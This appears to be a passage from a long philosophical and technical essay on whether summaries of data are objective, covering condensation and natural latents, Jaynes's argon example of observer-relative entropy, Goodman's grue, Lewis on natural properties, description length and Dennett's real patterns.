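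As we saw, the version of condensation that counts written symbols gains nothing from storing the bias of single flips. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a possible fix by Eisenstat. The notebook with every tag would specify probabilities for what the other notebooks contain, and likelier contents would take fewer bits. If 70% of a string's digits are ones, a one would take 0.51 bits and a zero 1.74, for an average of 0.88 bits per digit.

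### When do two good stores match?

Suppose two people each find a perfect condensation of the same given variables. For any group of those variables, each person can collect every latent that contributes to every variable in the group, including latents that also contribute to variables outside it. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem implies that each person's collection determines the other's. For words 1 and 2, for example, both collections must contain the topic and nothing else.

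The theorem compares collections of latents because single latents can differ. One person's private notebook for word 1 might contain the word itself, and another's might record only whether the word is the first or second option for the topic. Both notebooks add the same information once the topic is known.

A perfect condensation exists only under strict conditions. Each latent must be computable from any single given variable to which it contributes. The latents must also form a hierarchy. Each latent may depend on those with narrower tags only through what it contributes to them, and on the others only through latents that have all its tags and more. These conditions extend redundancy and mediation to many latents at once. When a condensation is slightly imperfect, some information may end up in latents with similar tags. The theorem then bounds how much uncertainty remains about one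 person's latents given a somewhat larger collection of the other person's.

In 2026 Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how condensation relates to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell look for one quantity that accounts for everything the parts share. If such a quantity exists, we can turn it into a condensation by giving it every tag and storing each part in its own notebook, and the total error is at most the sum of the approximation errors. The uniqueness of natural latents then follows as a special case of the objectivity theorem.

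The reverse construction is weaker. It starts from a good condensation and combines all the latents that contribute to more than one of a chosen set of given variables. The combination mediates between the chosen variables, but recovering it may take all but one of them, whereas a natural latent must be recoverable from any single one. The two definitions coincide when almost everything that two or more of the chosen variables share is common to all of them.

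Condensation is therefore more useful than a single natural latent for data with several levels. In Gillen and Chiang's example, the points form four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A condensation can keep the shape in one notebook for all the points, each group's centre in a notebook for that group, and each cluster's centre in a notebook for that cluster. A single natural latent over all the points would have to leave out the centres, because a point in one group gives no information about the other group's centre.

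### What the answer still depends on

Dependence on how often guests ask each question is easy to confuse with dependence on which questions are on the list.

In the ideal case, it makes no difference how often each question is asked, because a perfect condensation is optimal for every set of questions at once. This answers the worry that summaries merely reflect what someone happens to ask most.

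But the biased coin isn't an ideal case if the given variables are single flips. If some guests ask about one flip and the others ask about ten, the bias is worth storing only when fewer than about 90% of guests ask about one flip. Two observers with the same list of questions could therefore disagree about whether to have a concept of bias.

Demski notes that some lists don't allow even an approximately perfect condensation. One example is the list of all three questions that split the four microstates of the two bits A and B evenly: the value of A, the value of B, and whether the two differ. Any two of the answers are independent, so they have no information in common to put in a shared notebook. But three separate notebooks contain 3 bits in total, although the three answers together contain only 2.

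We could instead keep just A and B, and tag both notebooks with the question of whether the bits differ. Someone who asks all three questions then gets no excess text, but someone who asks only whether the bits differ gets 2 bits of text for a one-bit answer. We could equally well keep A and the comparison, or B and the comparison. Which store gives guests the least text overall depends on which question they ask least often on its own. This is the same tie as in the ugly duckling theorem, since a list that treats all the even splits alike gives no reason to regard A and B as basic and the comparison as derived.

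Even a perfect condensation depends on the list of questions. In the gas example, regrouping the three bits made a molecular detail the natural latent instead of the temperature. The same regrouping puts that detail in the shared notebook, and the condensation is still perfect. Anyone can make a detail a shared concept by listing two questions that both involve it.

Demski suggests treating the given variables as questions of interest rather than raw observations, because "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them". The given variables may be concepts that someone already believes in. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. But once the given variables are fixed, the mathematics gives conditions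 under which one set of latents is correct.

Kirchner's experiments show how much the list can matter in practice. Kirchner looked for shared latents in the activations of small language models, treating the word or word fragment at each position in a passage as a given variable. In 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, one learned feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", and so carried information about all eight positions. In random twelve-token stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each position separately. Kirchner stresses that the theory doesn't require positions as the given variables, and thinks grammatical units would probably work better on ordinary text. The experiments didn't test whether two good stores agree, which is what the theorem is about.

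The rule for fetching notebooks is another assumption. If clerks could choose notebooks more freely, the best store would have a separate notebook for every possible set of questions, containing only the answers to that set. The three-word example would need seven notebooks with 19 bits in total, instead of 4 bits, but no guest would receive a wasted bit. Shared concepts would then have no advantage unless the theory penalized storage, which condensation does not. Demski proposes a theory that balances the amount stored against the amount retrieved, and adds that condensation also ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks.

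### Agreement without a one-to-one match

Because perfect condensations are rare, Eisenstat's 2026 research programme uses a looser standard, *almost perfect condensation*. There must not be too many latents, and they must approximately satisfy the independence conditions. The recovery condition no longer requires any single given variable to reveal a latent, only that each latent be nearly certain to anyone who knows more than some fixed number of the given variables it contributes to. If that number is ten, the coin's bias meets this condition even when the given variables are single flips. Later work has shown that a nearly optimal conditioned score guarantees the independence and recovery conditions, although the converse needs a stronger recovery condition.

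Two such stores match more closely when the tags of the latents within each store differ more from one another. If, in both stores, the sets of given variables behind any two shared latents differ by more than the fixed number, the latents should match one to one. If this holds for only one store, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If it holds for neither, each latent in one store should still be nearly determined by a few in the other. Eisenstat has outlined these results but has not written out full proofs.

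Many ordinary subjects don't have such well-separated latents. Suppose one latent describes a tree's overall shape and another describes one of its branches. We can treat them as separate if the overall shape is clear from points that aren't on the branch. But a large branch is part of the overall shape, and there are branches of every size between the trunk and the twigs.

A random walk illustrates agreement in such a case. At each tick of a clock, a walker moves one step up or down with equal probability, and the given variables are the walker's positions at all times. You build a store by recording the position at a time near the middle. Given that position, the walks before and after it are independent, so you can divide each half in the same way, down to single steps. The independence conditions hold exactly wherever you make the cuts, provided you record the position at each one.

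Now suppose one person makes the first cut of a 1,000-step walk at step 500 and another makes it at step 480. The position at step 500 has about 5.5 bits of entropy. Knowing the position at step 480 still leaves 3.2 bits, so the two people's most important latents are different quantities. But if the second person's finer cuts include steps 496 and 504, knowing those positions leaves only 1.5 bits. No latent in one store has an exact counterpart in the other, but a few latents in the other store roughly determine it.

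The two people still agree substantially, since either could translate the other's summaries to a good approximation. But the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts stronger agreement than this. The two people share a body of information but divide it at different places, and nothing about the walk makes step 500 a better place to divide it than step 480.

Eisenstat suspects that the Ising magnet near its critical temperature may behave similarly. Its spins form large regions of aligned spins, which contain smaller regions of aligned spins, and so on down to single spins. This leaves no gap between scales at which to separate the latents. Physicists summarise such a magnet by renormalization and can choose among many averaging schemes. What the objectivity theorem implies about the relation between two of these schemes is an open problem.

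## Does thermodynamics already depend on which variables the observer controls?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that a gas or a crystal has an entropy only relative to the variables that an experimenter chooses to measure and control. On his view, entropy depends on this choice even though physicists have used both entropy and temperature for more than 150 years and agree on how to measure them. That history might make the two quantities seem safer examples of natural summaries than the points at which someone divides a random walk.

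When a body at temperature T slowly absorbs an amount of heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T, in joules per kelvin. Boltzmann's formula connects this with microstates:

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is a constant. Apart from the units, this is the uncertainty in bits of someone who knows only the macrostate and considers all its microstates equally likely. To apply the formula, we must first decide which microstates belong to the same macrostate.

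In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), Jaynes gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments uses temperature, pressure and volume as the variables, and another uses temperature, strain in one direction and electric polarisation. The entropy is a different function in each case, so Jaynes considers it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without specifying the variables. An entropy that took every variable into account would be zero for any crystal, because fixing every variable would leave only one microstate (W = 1).

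### Two kinds of argon

Put one mole of gas in each half of a box, at the same temperature and pressure, and remove the partition. If the gases are different, each expands into twice the volume, and its entropy rises by R ln 2, where R is the gas constant. The total increase is

ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K.

When two different gases that each fill half of a box mix, the entropy increases by one bit per molecule, which is the information needed to specify which half the molecule is in. If the gases are the same, the molecules still mix but the entropy doesn't change.

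The entropy increase is 11.5 J/K however similar the two gases are, but zero if they are identical. Physicists call this the Gibbs paradox, after J. Willard Gibbs, who discussed it in the 1870s. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, also credits Gibbs with the solution, which is that the entropy change depends on what it would take to restore the original macrostate. With two different gases, restoring it means returning each gas to its own half, which requires work. With a single gas, putting the partition back is enough, because the macrostate doesn't specify which molecule is where.

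Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which nobody can tell apart until the discovery of an element called Whifnium. Only A2 dissolves in Whifnium, so a Whifnium piston lets A2 through but blocks A1. A piston made of a second new element does the reverse. Suppose one chemist, Alice, has both kinds of piston and another, Bob, has neither.

Alice starts with A1 in the left half of the box and A2 in the right. Each gas can pass through one piston and push the other, so both do work as they spread. Heat from the surroundings keeps the gases at 300 K, so Alice gets RT ln 2, or about 1,730 J, from each, for a total of about 3,460 J. Bob calculates an entropy change of zero for mixing the same argon and correctly predicts that he can get no work from it.

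If someone just removes the partition, Alice says that the entropy of the argon has risen by 11.5 J/K, and Bob says that it hasn't changed. Both answers are possible even if Alice and Bob agree on the path each atom took. Alice's figure measures her lost opportunity to get work, an opportunity Bob never had.

Bob has a problem only if Alice uses her pistons and he doesn't know what they do. The table gives the entropy changes in J/K.

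| Experiment | Surroundings | Argon, for Bob | Total for Bob | Argon, for Alice | Total for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the partition | 0 | 0 | 0 | +11.5 | +11.5 |
| Slow mixing with both pistons | −11.5 | 0 | −11.5 | +11.5 | 0 |

In the second experiment, Bob sees heat turn entirely into work with no other change, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Jaynes therefore restates the law to say that nobody can reproducibly lower the total entropy by manipulating only the variables that define the macrostates. An apparent violation is then a reason to look for a missed variable. Alice could face the same surprise if A2 turned out to come in two kinds.

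### Is it only ignorance?

Jaynes often described entropy as a measure of human information. Shalizi and Moore object in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, on this view, an ice cube melts when somebody becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. This is a good objection to treating entropy as only a state of mind, but it doesn't refute the argon example. If Bob reads about the two kinds of argon, he still can't get any work out of them without the pistons. If he mistakenly believes that some other gas has two kinds, he may expect 3,460 J of work and get none.

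Alice can choose not to use her pistons and work with Bob's variables instead. She will then predict every experiment that doesn't involve the pistons as well as he does. Knowledge matters through what it lets people do, since someone has to know what the pistons do in order to use them. In 1965, Jaynes had already interpreted W as a measure of both our ignorance of the microstate and how little control an experimenter has over it. Each time the experimenter prepares the same macrostate, the microstate varies at random among the W possibilities.

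Alice and Bob assign different entropies in this example but the same temperature. For a fixed volume and composition, 1/T is the rate at which entropy rises with energy, and their entropies differ by an amount that doesn't depend on energy. This makes temperature a better candidate than entropy for a summary that different observers share. But temperature can still depend on what a thermometer interacts with. In some crystals, the spins of the nuclei can stay at a different temperature from the vibrations of the atoms for minutes.

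### Which macrostates predict their own future?

Shalizi and Moore accept that people start with variables they can observe and care about. They then ask whether these variables are Markovian, meaning that once the current values are known, earlier values don't improve predictions of future ones. If earlier values do improve predictions, the macrostates omit information needed for the best prediction.

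For example, if we record only the position of a particle moving at constant velocity, we need at least two readings to predict the next one, but one reading is enough if we also record its velocity. Similarly, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields it was in before, but we don't need that history once we know its current magnetisation. The test can also remove distinctions. In some liquid crystals, turning a molecule end over end makes no physical difference, so recording which end points up doesn't improve any prediction.

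Shalizi and Moore find the missing distinctions by grouping histories that imply the same futures, as in the older method related to the information bottleneck. For any starting set of observables, there is a unique coarsest refinement with Markovian dynamics, and no other set of macrostates predicts those observables better.

The starting set still matters. A single macrostate that contains every microstate passes the test trivially, and so does the full microstate. Both Alice's and Bob's variables pass as long as nobody uses the pistons. If Alice uses them, Bob's variables fail, which gives him an objective reason to add another.

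Shalizi and Moore also compare levels of description by the fraction of information in the present state that helps predict the next one. For a cubic centimetre of argon, they estimate this fraction at 87% for the total energy over a millisecond, but only 50% for the microstate over a nanosecond. The comparison shows one advantage of the coarse description, but the fraction can't be used alone to choose the best summary, because an unchanging label, like the broadcasters' logos in the satellite videos, would score 100%.

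They conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions". They also say they can't explain why temperature is a good macroscopic variable for almost everything. If some summaries are natural, this is the fact that most needs explaining. Part of the explanation may be that almost all physical systems can exchange energy, and their temperatures determine which way it flows.

### Coarse-graining without poor eyesight

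Physicists often justify coarse-graining by the limits of measurement. A drop of ink in water spreads into ever finer threads, and the water looks evenly blue once the threads are too fine to see. Robertson (2018) argues in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* that imprecise measurement is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify a coarse-graining. The variables we can measure may not obey any useful equation of their own, so imprecision isn't sufficient. Nor is it necessary, because physicists derive such equations without considering a microscope's resolution, and a better microscope is unlikely to change them.

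Robertson instead justifies a coarse-graining by the autonomous equations it yields, in which the summary's future depends only on its present. The derivation splits a probability distribution over microstates into a relevant part, which the summary keeps, and an irrelevant part. The exact equation for the relevant part has one term that depends on the initial irrelevant part and another that depends on the relevant part's history. The first term disappears if the initial irrelevant part is zero. The second depends only on the present if the influence of the past fades much faster than the relevant part changes.

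We can test a coarse-graining by doing the calculation twice, first discarding the supposedly irrelevant details after every short step, then following all the details and discarding them only at the end. If the results agree, the discarded details didn't matter to the summary.

The results disagree for the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn demonstrated in 1950. Nuclei in a magnetic field rotate at slightly different rates, so they fall out of step and their total magnetisation fades. A radio pulse then brings them back into step, as runners of different speeds would return to the starting line together if they turned round at the same moment. The magnetisation reappears, which nobody could have predicted from its value just before the pulse.

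Whether a coarse-graining passes this test is a fact about the system, which answers the objection that coarse-graining merely reflects an observer's inability to see fine detail. But more than one coarse-graining can pass. A fluid's local densities and its overall totals can each obey their own equations, and Shalizi and Moore note that the two are used to answer different questions.

Robertson also acknowledges that the derivation assumes the direction of time. Running the same procedure backwards would give an equation in which entropy rises towards the past, contrary to what we observe.

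### Was the past special, or are we?

Many physicists explain the low entropy of the past by supposing that the universe began in an extremely unusual microstate. Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, suggests that the microstate may be ordinary and that we instead interact with the rest of the world through an unusual set of variables.

His example is a box of moving balls. We colour yellow every ball that starts in the right half, and the yellow balls then spread through the box. With 1,000 balls, half of them yellow, the number of yellow balls on the right falls from 500 to about 250, and the entropy defined by that number rises by about 495 bits. If we instead colour red the balls that end in the left half, the entropy defined by the number of red balls on the left falls over the same period, even though the balls move in the same way.

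Colouring the balls looks like an arbitrary choice, so Rovelli replaces it with a physical interaction. He adds light balls, each attracted to the centre of mass of one group of the original balls. A light ball then responds to the rest of the box through a single variable, regardless of what anyone thinks. Similarly, air in a cylinder has one entropy function if it interacts with the outside through an ordinary piston, and another if it does so through two pistons, one permeable to oxygen and the other to nitrogen.

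Rovelli conjectures that any sufficiently complex system contains some part for which the entropy of the rest rises steadily in one direction of time. But such a part may be extremely rare. If 500 of 1,000 balls are on the right, a random choice of 500 balls picks exactly those about once in 10^299 tries. Rovelli accepts that this shifts the problem, but replies that living things need rising entropy, so we could only find ourselves in such a part. *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and the past low entropy* (2018), a later paper on the idea, acknowledges that the original proposal did not make clear in what sense we belong to a special enough part. *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) still calls the proposal speculative.

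The philosopher David Albert objected that nature has only a few fundamental interactions, so real couplings aren't as arbitrary as those of the light balls. Rovelli replies that a few interactions can provide countless channels. For instance, a radio picks out one band of frequencies, and our eyes reduce light to three colour variables.

This shows that our couplings are selective, but not that they are selective in the way the proposal needs. Eyes and radios select by frequency, whereas the yellow balls have nothing in common except where they started. Thermometers, telescopes and chemical tests respond to very different variables, yet all show entropy rising in the same direction of time. Rovelli could reply that we built these instruments and that they belong to the same special part of the world as we do, but this would make the proposal hard to test.

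The physicist James Hartle raised the related point that the variables we use are averages of conserved quantities over regions of space and time, and these seem far from arbitrary. Rovelli answers that such averages still carry a vast amount of information, and that in quantum gravity the division into regions may itself depend on perspective. That answer relies on physics that nobody has yet worked out.

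### Does "relative" mean "subjective"?

Entropy could be relative to three different things, and only the first would make it subjective in the ordinary sense.

| Relative to | What would change the entropy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Someone changes their mind | Bob becomes convinced that argon has two kinds |
| Means of control | Someone gains or loses a device | Bob acquires Alice's pistons |
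| Physical couplings | Systems interact through different variables | A natural membrane lets only A2 through, with nobody present |

The argon example supports the second and third kinds of relativity. Which devices Bob has and how much work they can extract are facts that he can be wrong about. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, compare this with special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on the time in any given frame. They conclude that such quantities are less fundamental, not less objective. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, also argue that the division into objective and subjective is too coarse.

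*Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025) shows that the limited precision of instruments can change quantities such as entropy and work, but the relations between them, including the second law, keep the same form.

Objectivity in this sense doesn't guarantee that observers will use the same summaries. Alice can calculate Bob's entropy by ignoring the difference between A1 and A2, but he can't calculate hers without information about that difference. Suppose a third chemist, Carol, can separate argon atoms by a property unrelated to the one Alice uses. Alice and Carol may then assign different entropies to the same box, and neither can calculate the other's from her own variables, although both agree on the box's temperature and pressure. Someone with both sets of pistons could calculate both entropies, but might still miss a difference between the atoms that nobody has yet learned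 to use.

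## Are some properties natural in themselves?

Alice and Carol sort argon atoms by different properties, and neither has a reason to adopt the other's entropy. Some philosophers would say that one of those properties might still mark a deeper division in nature, regardless of what anyone can measure or control. If so, some lists of variables would be objectively better than others, and an observer who used a worse one would be making a mistake.

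The modern debate owes much to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before 2100 is blue. The puzzle is to explain why nobody believes this.

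Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. "Grue" looks defective because we define it using "green", "blue" and a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then) would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2100, otherwise bleen".

If everything is either green or blue, two bits describe each thing in the puzzle. Let C be 1 for green things and 0 for blue ones, and let E be 1 for things that someone examines before 2100 and 0 for the rest. Something is grue exactly when C equals E. "Grue" is the same kind of comparison as "whether T equals N1", which became a natural latent when we regrouped the three bits of the gas. Anyone who knows E can work out whether a thing is grue from C, or C from whether it is grue, so there is no logical reason to prefer describing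 things by C and E rather than by grue and E. Eberhardt's causal version of grue relies on the same symmetry.

Goodman's own solution was to trust the predicates that people have often used in predictions. This selects "green" for us, but it would select "grue" for a community that had often used "grue" instead.

### Lewis's elite properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts every class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so counting shared properties can't explain resemblance, as the ugly duckling theorem showed for finite cases. To explain it, Lewis singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause.

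Some properties are perfectly natural. Lewis looks to physics to identify them, and negative charge is a likely example. Together they should be just enough to describe the world completely. Other properties are natural to the degree that they have short, simple definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, if adjacency and charge are perfectly natural, "next to something charged" is more natural than "next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged". The ranking is meant to hold regardless of anyone's interests, even in a universe without intelligent life.

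Defining both terms from fundamental physics, rather than from either speaker's vocabulary, breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue". The definition of "grue" is presumably longer, because it has to define both green and blue and include a date.

In a 2011 book, Theodore Sider extends the idea from properties to the structure of the world as a whole. He asks whether even words such as "and" and "there is" match that structure, and holds that either "and" or "or" does. He also holds that the notion of structure is itself part of the structure. On his view, someone who thinks in the wrong terms carves up the world incorrectly even if all their beliefs are true. *Is Naturalness Natural?* argues, by contrast, that being perfectly natural is not a very natural property.

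### Putnam's argument and reference magnetism

Lewis also used naturalness to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam. Suppose a theory passes every possible test but implies, apparently falsely, that the emeralds nobody will ever examine are blue. If the only constraint on what our words refer to is that we intend them to refer to whatever makes our theory true, then "blue" can refer to a class that contains the sky, sapphires and all the unexamined emeralds, and the theory is true. Putnam argued that almost any theory has such an interpretation in almost any world, so an ideal theory can hardly be false.

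One response is to add a constraint, for example that a word must refer to things that cause people to use it. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, and that we could reinterpret "cause" as well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers that an interpretation has to obey the constraint, not just make the sentence stating it true.

Lewis favours the constraint that some things and classes are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, green things are less eligible than either, and grue things are less eligible still, though all four are more eligible than the vast majority of classes. The correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents with the truth of the theory. A class made of sapphires, the sky and some buried emeralds has low eligibility, so the theory about emeralds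 can be false after all. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism.

Scholars disagree about whether Lewis accepted reference magnetism. In *Against magnetism*, Schwarz (2014) finds no evidence that he did, and argues that Lewis's actual account of language gives good reasons to reject it. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, treats "meaning is use plus naturalness" as a fallible rule of thumb, not as Lewis's theory. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride reply that Lewis's earlier work explained only the truth conditions of whole sentences, and that magnetism explains what single words refer to. Schwarz objects in turn, in *Lewis on magnetism*, that the view gives sensible results only for expressively rich languages.

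The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the 1984 version as a toy theory. It notes that, under this version, if a distant planet happened to fit our beliefs about Earth better than Earth does, our names would refer to things on that planet. Lewis's fuller theory avoids this problem by starting from what people believe and want.

The most useful version of magnetism for natural summaries is a modest one from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*. On this version, a more natural property is easier to refer to, other things being equal. For instance, intelligent beings elsewhere, if there are any, are much more likely to have a word for triangles than for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as any other. This is very close to the natural abstraction hypothesis applied to words, so it can't independently support that hypothesis unless something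 else explains why natural properties are easier to refer to.

### Does the ranking reach temperature and trees?

Requiring a short definition excludes nearly all coarse-grainings. A system with 1,000 microstates has 2^1,000 possible classes of microstates. A language with two symbols has fewer than 2^100 expressions shorter than 100 symbols, so fewer than one class in 2^900 can have a definition that short. Definition length can also distinguish pressure from a scrambled version of pressure, which is not possible by counting the questions that a summary answers.

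Among properties with short definitions, simplicity is a poor guide to which ones are useful. In a dilute gas of identical atoms, temperature is proportional to the average squared speed, but the average cubed speed is just as easy to define. Suppose an atom moving at speed 5 hits an identical atom at rest, and the two leave at right angles with speeds of 3 and 4. The sum of their squared speeds stays at 25, while the sum of their cubed speeds falls from 125 to 91.

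| Quantity | Before the collision | After the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of speeds | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of squared speeds | 25 | 25 |
| Sum of cubed speeds | 125 | 91 |

Only the sum of squares, which is proportional to the energy, is unchanged by the collision and so helps predict the gas's future. A supporter of Lewis can reply that energy also appears in simple laws of nature, but this justifies the summary mainly by its role in those laws rather than by the length of its definition.

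Trees raise the opposite problem. A definition of "tree" in terms of particles would be enormous, and "tree or electron" adds only a few symbols to it, so "tree or electron" comes out almost as natural as "tree". "Electron within a metre of exactly seven other electrons" has a far shorter definition than either, so it comes out much more natural, although nobody has any use for it. Sider raised a further difficulty in 1995. If green and grue both have only infinite definitions in fundamental terms, they come out equally natural.

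One remedy is to let every science contribute perfectly natural properties, so that biology could supply "tree" directly. Dorr and Hawthorne mention such a view and point out that it conflicts with the demand that perfectly natural properties be independent of one another. Temperature, for example, is not independent of the motions of atoms, which fix it. Someone who cares mainly about coarse-grainings could reasonably give up independence, but would then need another way to decide which sciences and which of their terms qualify.

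### Can one ranking do every job?

Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven claims that Lewis makes about naturalness. For instance, the perfectly natural properties determine everything else, appear in simple statements of the laws, and distinguish any two things that aren't perfect duplicates. The more natural a property is, the more it makes for similarity and the easier it is to refer to. They take no side on whether to accept naturalness, but recommend asking how many of these claims a single ranking of properties can satisfy.

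Mass shows how the roles can conflict. Two particles with different masses are plausibly never duplicates, so some perfectly natural property must distinguish them. The obvious candidates are exact masses, such as 4.183748 grams. But exact masses are very hard to refer to, because the slightest difference in how people fixed their units would have changed which mass they picked out. Laws relating mass to other quantities would also become giant disjunctions, with a clause for each exact mass. And exact masses exclude one another, so they aren't fully independent.

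Ordinary concepts cause a different conflict, because being a table, being red and being a battle all seem easy to refer to, although none has a short definition in fundamental terms. One can reply that these words are vague, so none of them refers to exactly one property. This protects the link between definition length and reference, but the same reply applies to "tree", which is a serious problem for anyone who wants that word to name a natural summary.

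The choice of variables also arises at the fundamental level. Mathematicians can build topology on open regions or on closed ones, since the closed regions are the complements of the open ones. Alfred Tarski based Euclidean geometry on "between" and "congruent", while Mario Pieri used only "x and y are equally far from z". None of these starting points is obviously the natural one. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that it may be vague which of them is perfectly natural.

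Requiring the fundamental list to be complete and free of redundancy doesn't determine which properties belong on it. If F and G are independent properties on such a list, we can replace G with "F if and only if G" and still recover G from F and the new property. Grue was defined from green in the same way. Dorr and Hawthorne make this point with a slightly different example, which the one here corrects. Theirs fails because its two new properties are negations of each other.

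### Relative naturalness

Some sceptics accept that we need to distinguish natural from unnatural properties, but deny that the distinction exists in the world itself. Barry Taylor, for instance, argued in 1993 that it should be relative to a theory, so that a chemist's theory would determine one set of natural properties and a biologist's another. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* reworks Lewis's accounts of several topics, including reference, so that they don't need perfectly natural properties.

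Shamik Dasgupta (2018) raises a different objection by applying Goodman's trick to naturalness itself. He introduces "graturalness", which ranks grue above green, and asks why anyone should care about naturalness instead. If the answer is that natural properties make things similar, he responds that gratural properties make things "grimilar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this strategy is so general that it might undermine any claim that something is valuable for its own sake. That is a fair reply about value, but convergence requires a process that leads different observers to natural properties, whether or not they value naturalness, and Lewis's ranking doesn't describe one.

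These objections also don't show that classification is up to us. The encyclopedia's article points out that even if no single ranking plays all the roles, each role may still have its own objective ranking. For coarse-grainings, the most important role is helping someone predict, and two substitutes for naturalness address prediction more directly.

### Description length

Algorithmic information theory measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Write K_L(x) for that length in bits, when x is the data and L the programming language. The measure needs no elite properties, but it does depend on L. For any two general-purpose languages L and M, however, someone can write an interpreter in L that runs programs in M. If the interpreter takes c bits, then

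K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c.

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x, and the same argument works in the other direction with another constant. If both constants are 1,000 bits and the shortest description of some data in one language takes a million bits, the shortest description in the other will be within 0.1% of that length.

This approach handles the concept of a tree better than Lewis's ranking does. A concept can have a long definition if it shortens other descriptions by more than that length in total. If storing the concept of a tree takes 100,000 bits but saves 100 bits in each of a million photographs of countryside, it saves almost 100 million bits overall. "Electron within a metre of exactly seven others" has a short definition but saves nothing. The result depends on the data, since the concept of a tree would save nothing in a million recordings from a radio telescope.

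The choice of language matters most when descriptions are short, as descriptions of individual concepts often are. A constant of 1,000 bits can easily reverse the order of two concepts whose descriptions differ by 20 bits.

Extra data doesn't always help either. Suppose "all emeralds are green" is 20 bits shorter than "all emeralds are grue" in one language, and 20 bits longer in another. The standard way of turning lengths into probabilities halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, so a speaker of the first language favours green by about a million to one, and a speaker of the second favours grue by the same odds. Examining more emeralds before 2100 leaves both sets of odds unchanged, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about them. After 2100, a single newly discovered emerald would settle the question.

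We could insist on a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties. Lewis does this when he measures the simplicity of laws, because a language with one word for "is part of a world exactly like ours" could state the whole truth about the world in a sentence. But description length would then depend on naturalness, so it couldn't replace it.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" uses compression to decide what exists. It counts a pattern as real if some description of the data that uses the pattern is shorter than a list of every bit. Dennett mainly wanted to defend the reality of beliefs, but his best-known illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who recognises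 a glider on an otherwise empty grid can tell that after 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells, without applying the rule 4,000 times as someone who sees only cells would have to.

Gliders don't appear in the cellular automaton's rule, yet anyone who predicts its behavior without them does an enormous amount of unnecessary work. The same is true of temperature. On this view, a pattern's reality depends on how it could help someone make predictions, whether or not anyone ever uses it.

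A pattern may also have exceptions, and Dennett allows that two observers can then see different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. For example, one observer might describe a row of 1,000 black or white dots with a simple 30-bit rule that gets 10% of them wrong. If the errors look random, listing them takes another 469 bits. A second observer might use a more complicated 418-bit rule that gets only 1% wrong, which adds 81 bits. Both descriptions come to 499 bits. The first rule suits someone with a small memory, and the second suits someone for whom errors do more harm.

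James Ladyman and Don Ross built a general metaphysics on this idea in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), in which to exist is to be a real pattern. Roughly, they require that a real pattern support predictions beyond the data already in hand, and that no other real pattern do the same job more efficiently. They also hold that what exists is relative to scale, so a gear can be real at the scale of a workshop without appearing in any useful description of a galaxy. Their account fits coarse-grainings better than Lewis's single ranking does, because it lets temperature and trees be real without a short definition in terms of particles.

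Their requirement also excludes "all emeralds are grue" if emeralds stay green. But whether they do depends on emeralds that nobody has examined yet, so the requirement can't help anyone choose between "green" and "grue" before 2100. It could still be a valid standard for what is real, since such a standard need not include a method for finding out.

Ladyman and Ross ask what any physically possible observer could predict, so that what is real doesn't depend on human abilities. By this standard, a great many patterns are real. The distinctions that Alice and Carol draw between argon atoms are both real, but neither chemist has to track the other's, and Bob doesn't have to track either.

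## Do observers with different senses and goals reach the same summaries?

Even if a great many patterns are real, very different observers might still track the same few, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Soto challenged Wentworth on this point in 2024, having already argued that knowing the pressure doesn't let you answer more questions than knowing a scrambled summary does.

### One particle in a box

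Soto suggested that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns, and would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one particle. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that the gas is chaotic, so its pressure, temperature and volume contain everything a realistic observer can learn now about its state much later. That state includes the particle's position, so the same three quantities predict it as well as anything could.

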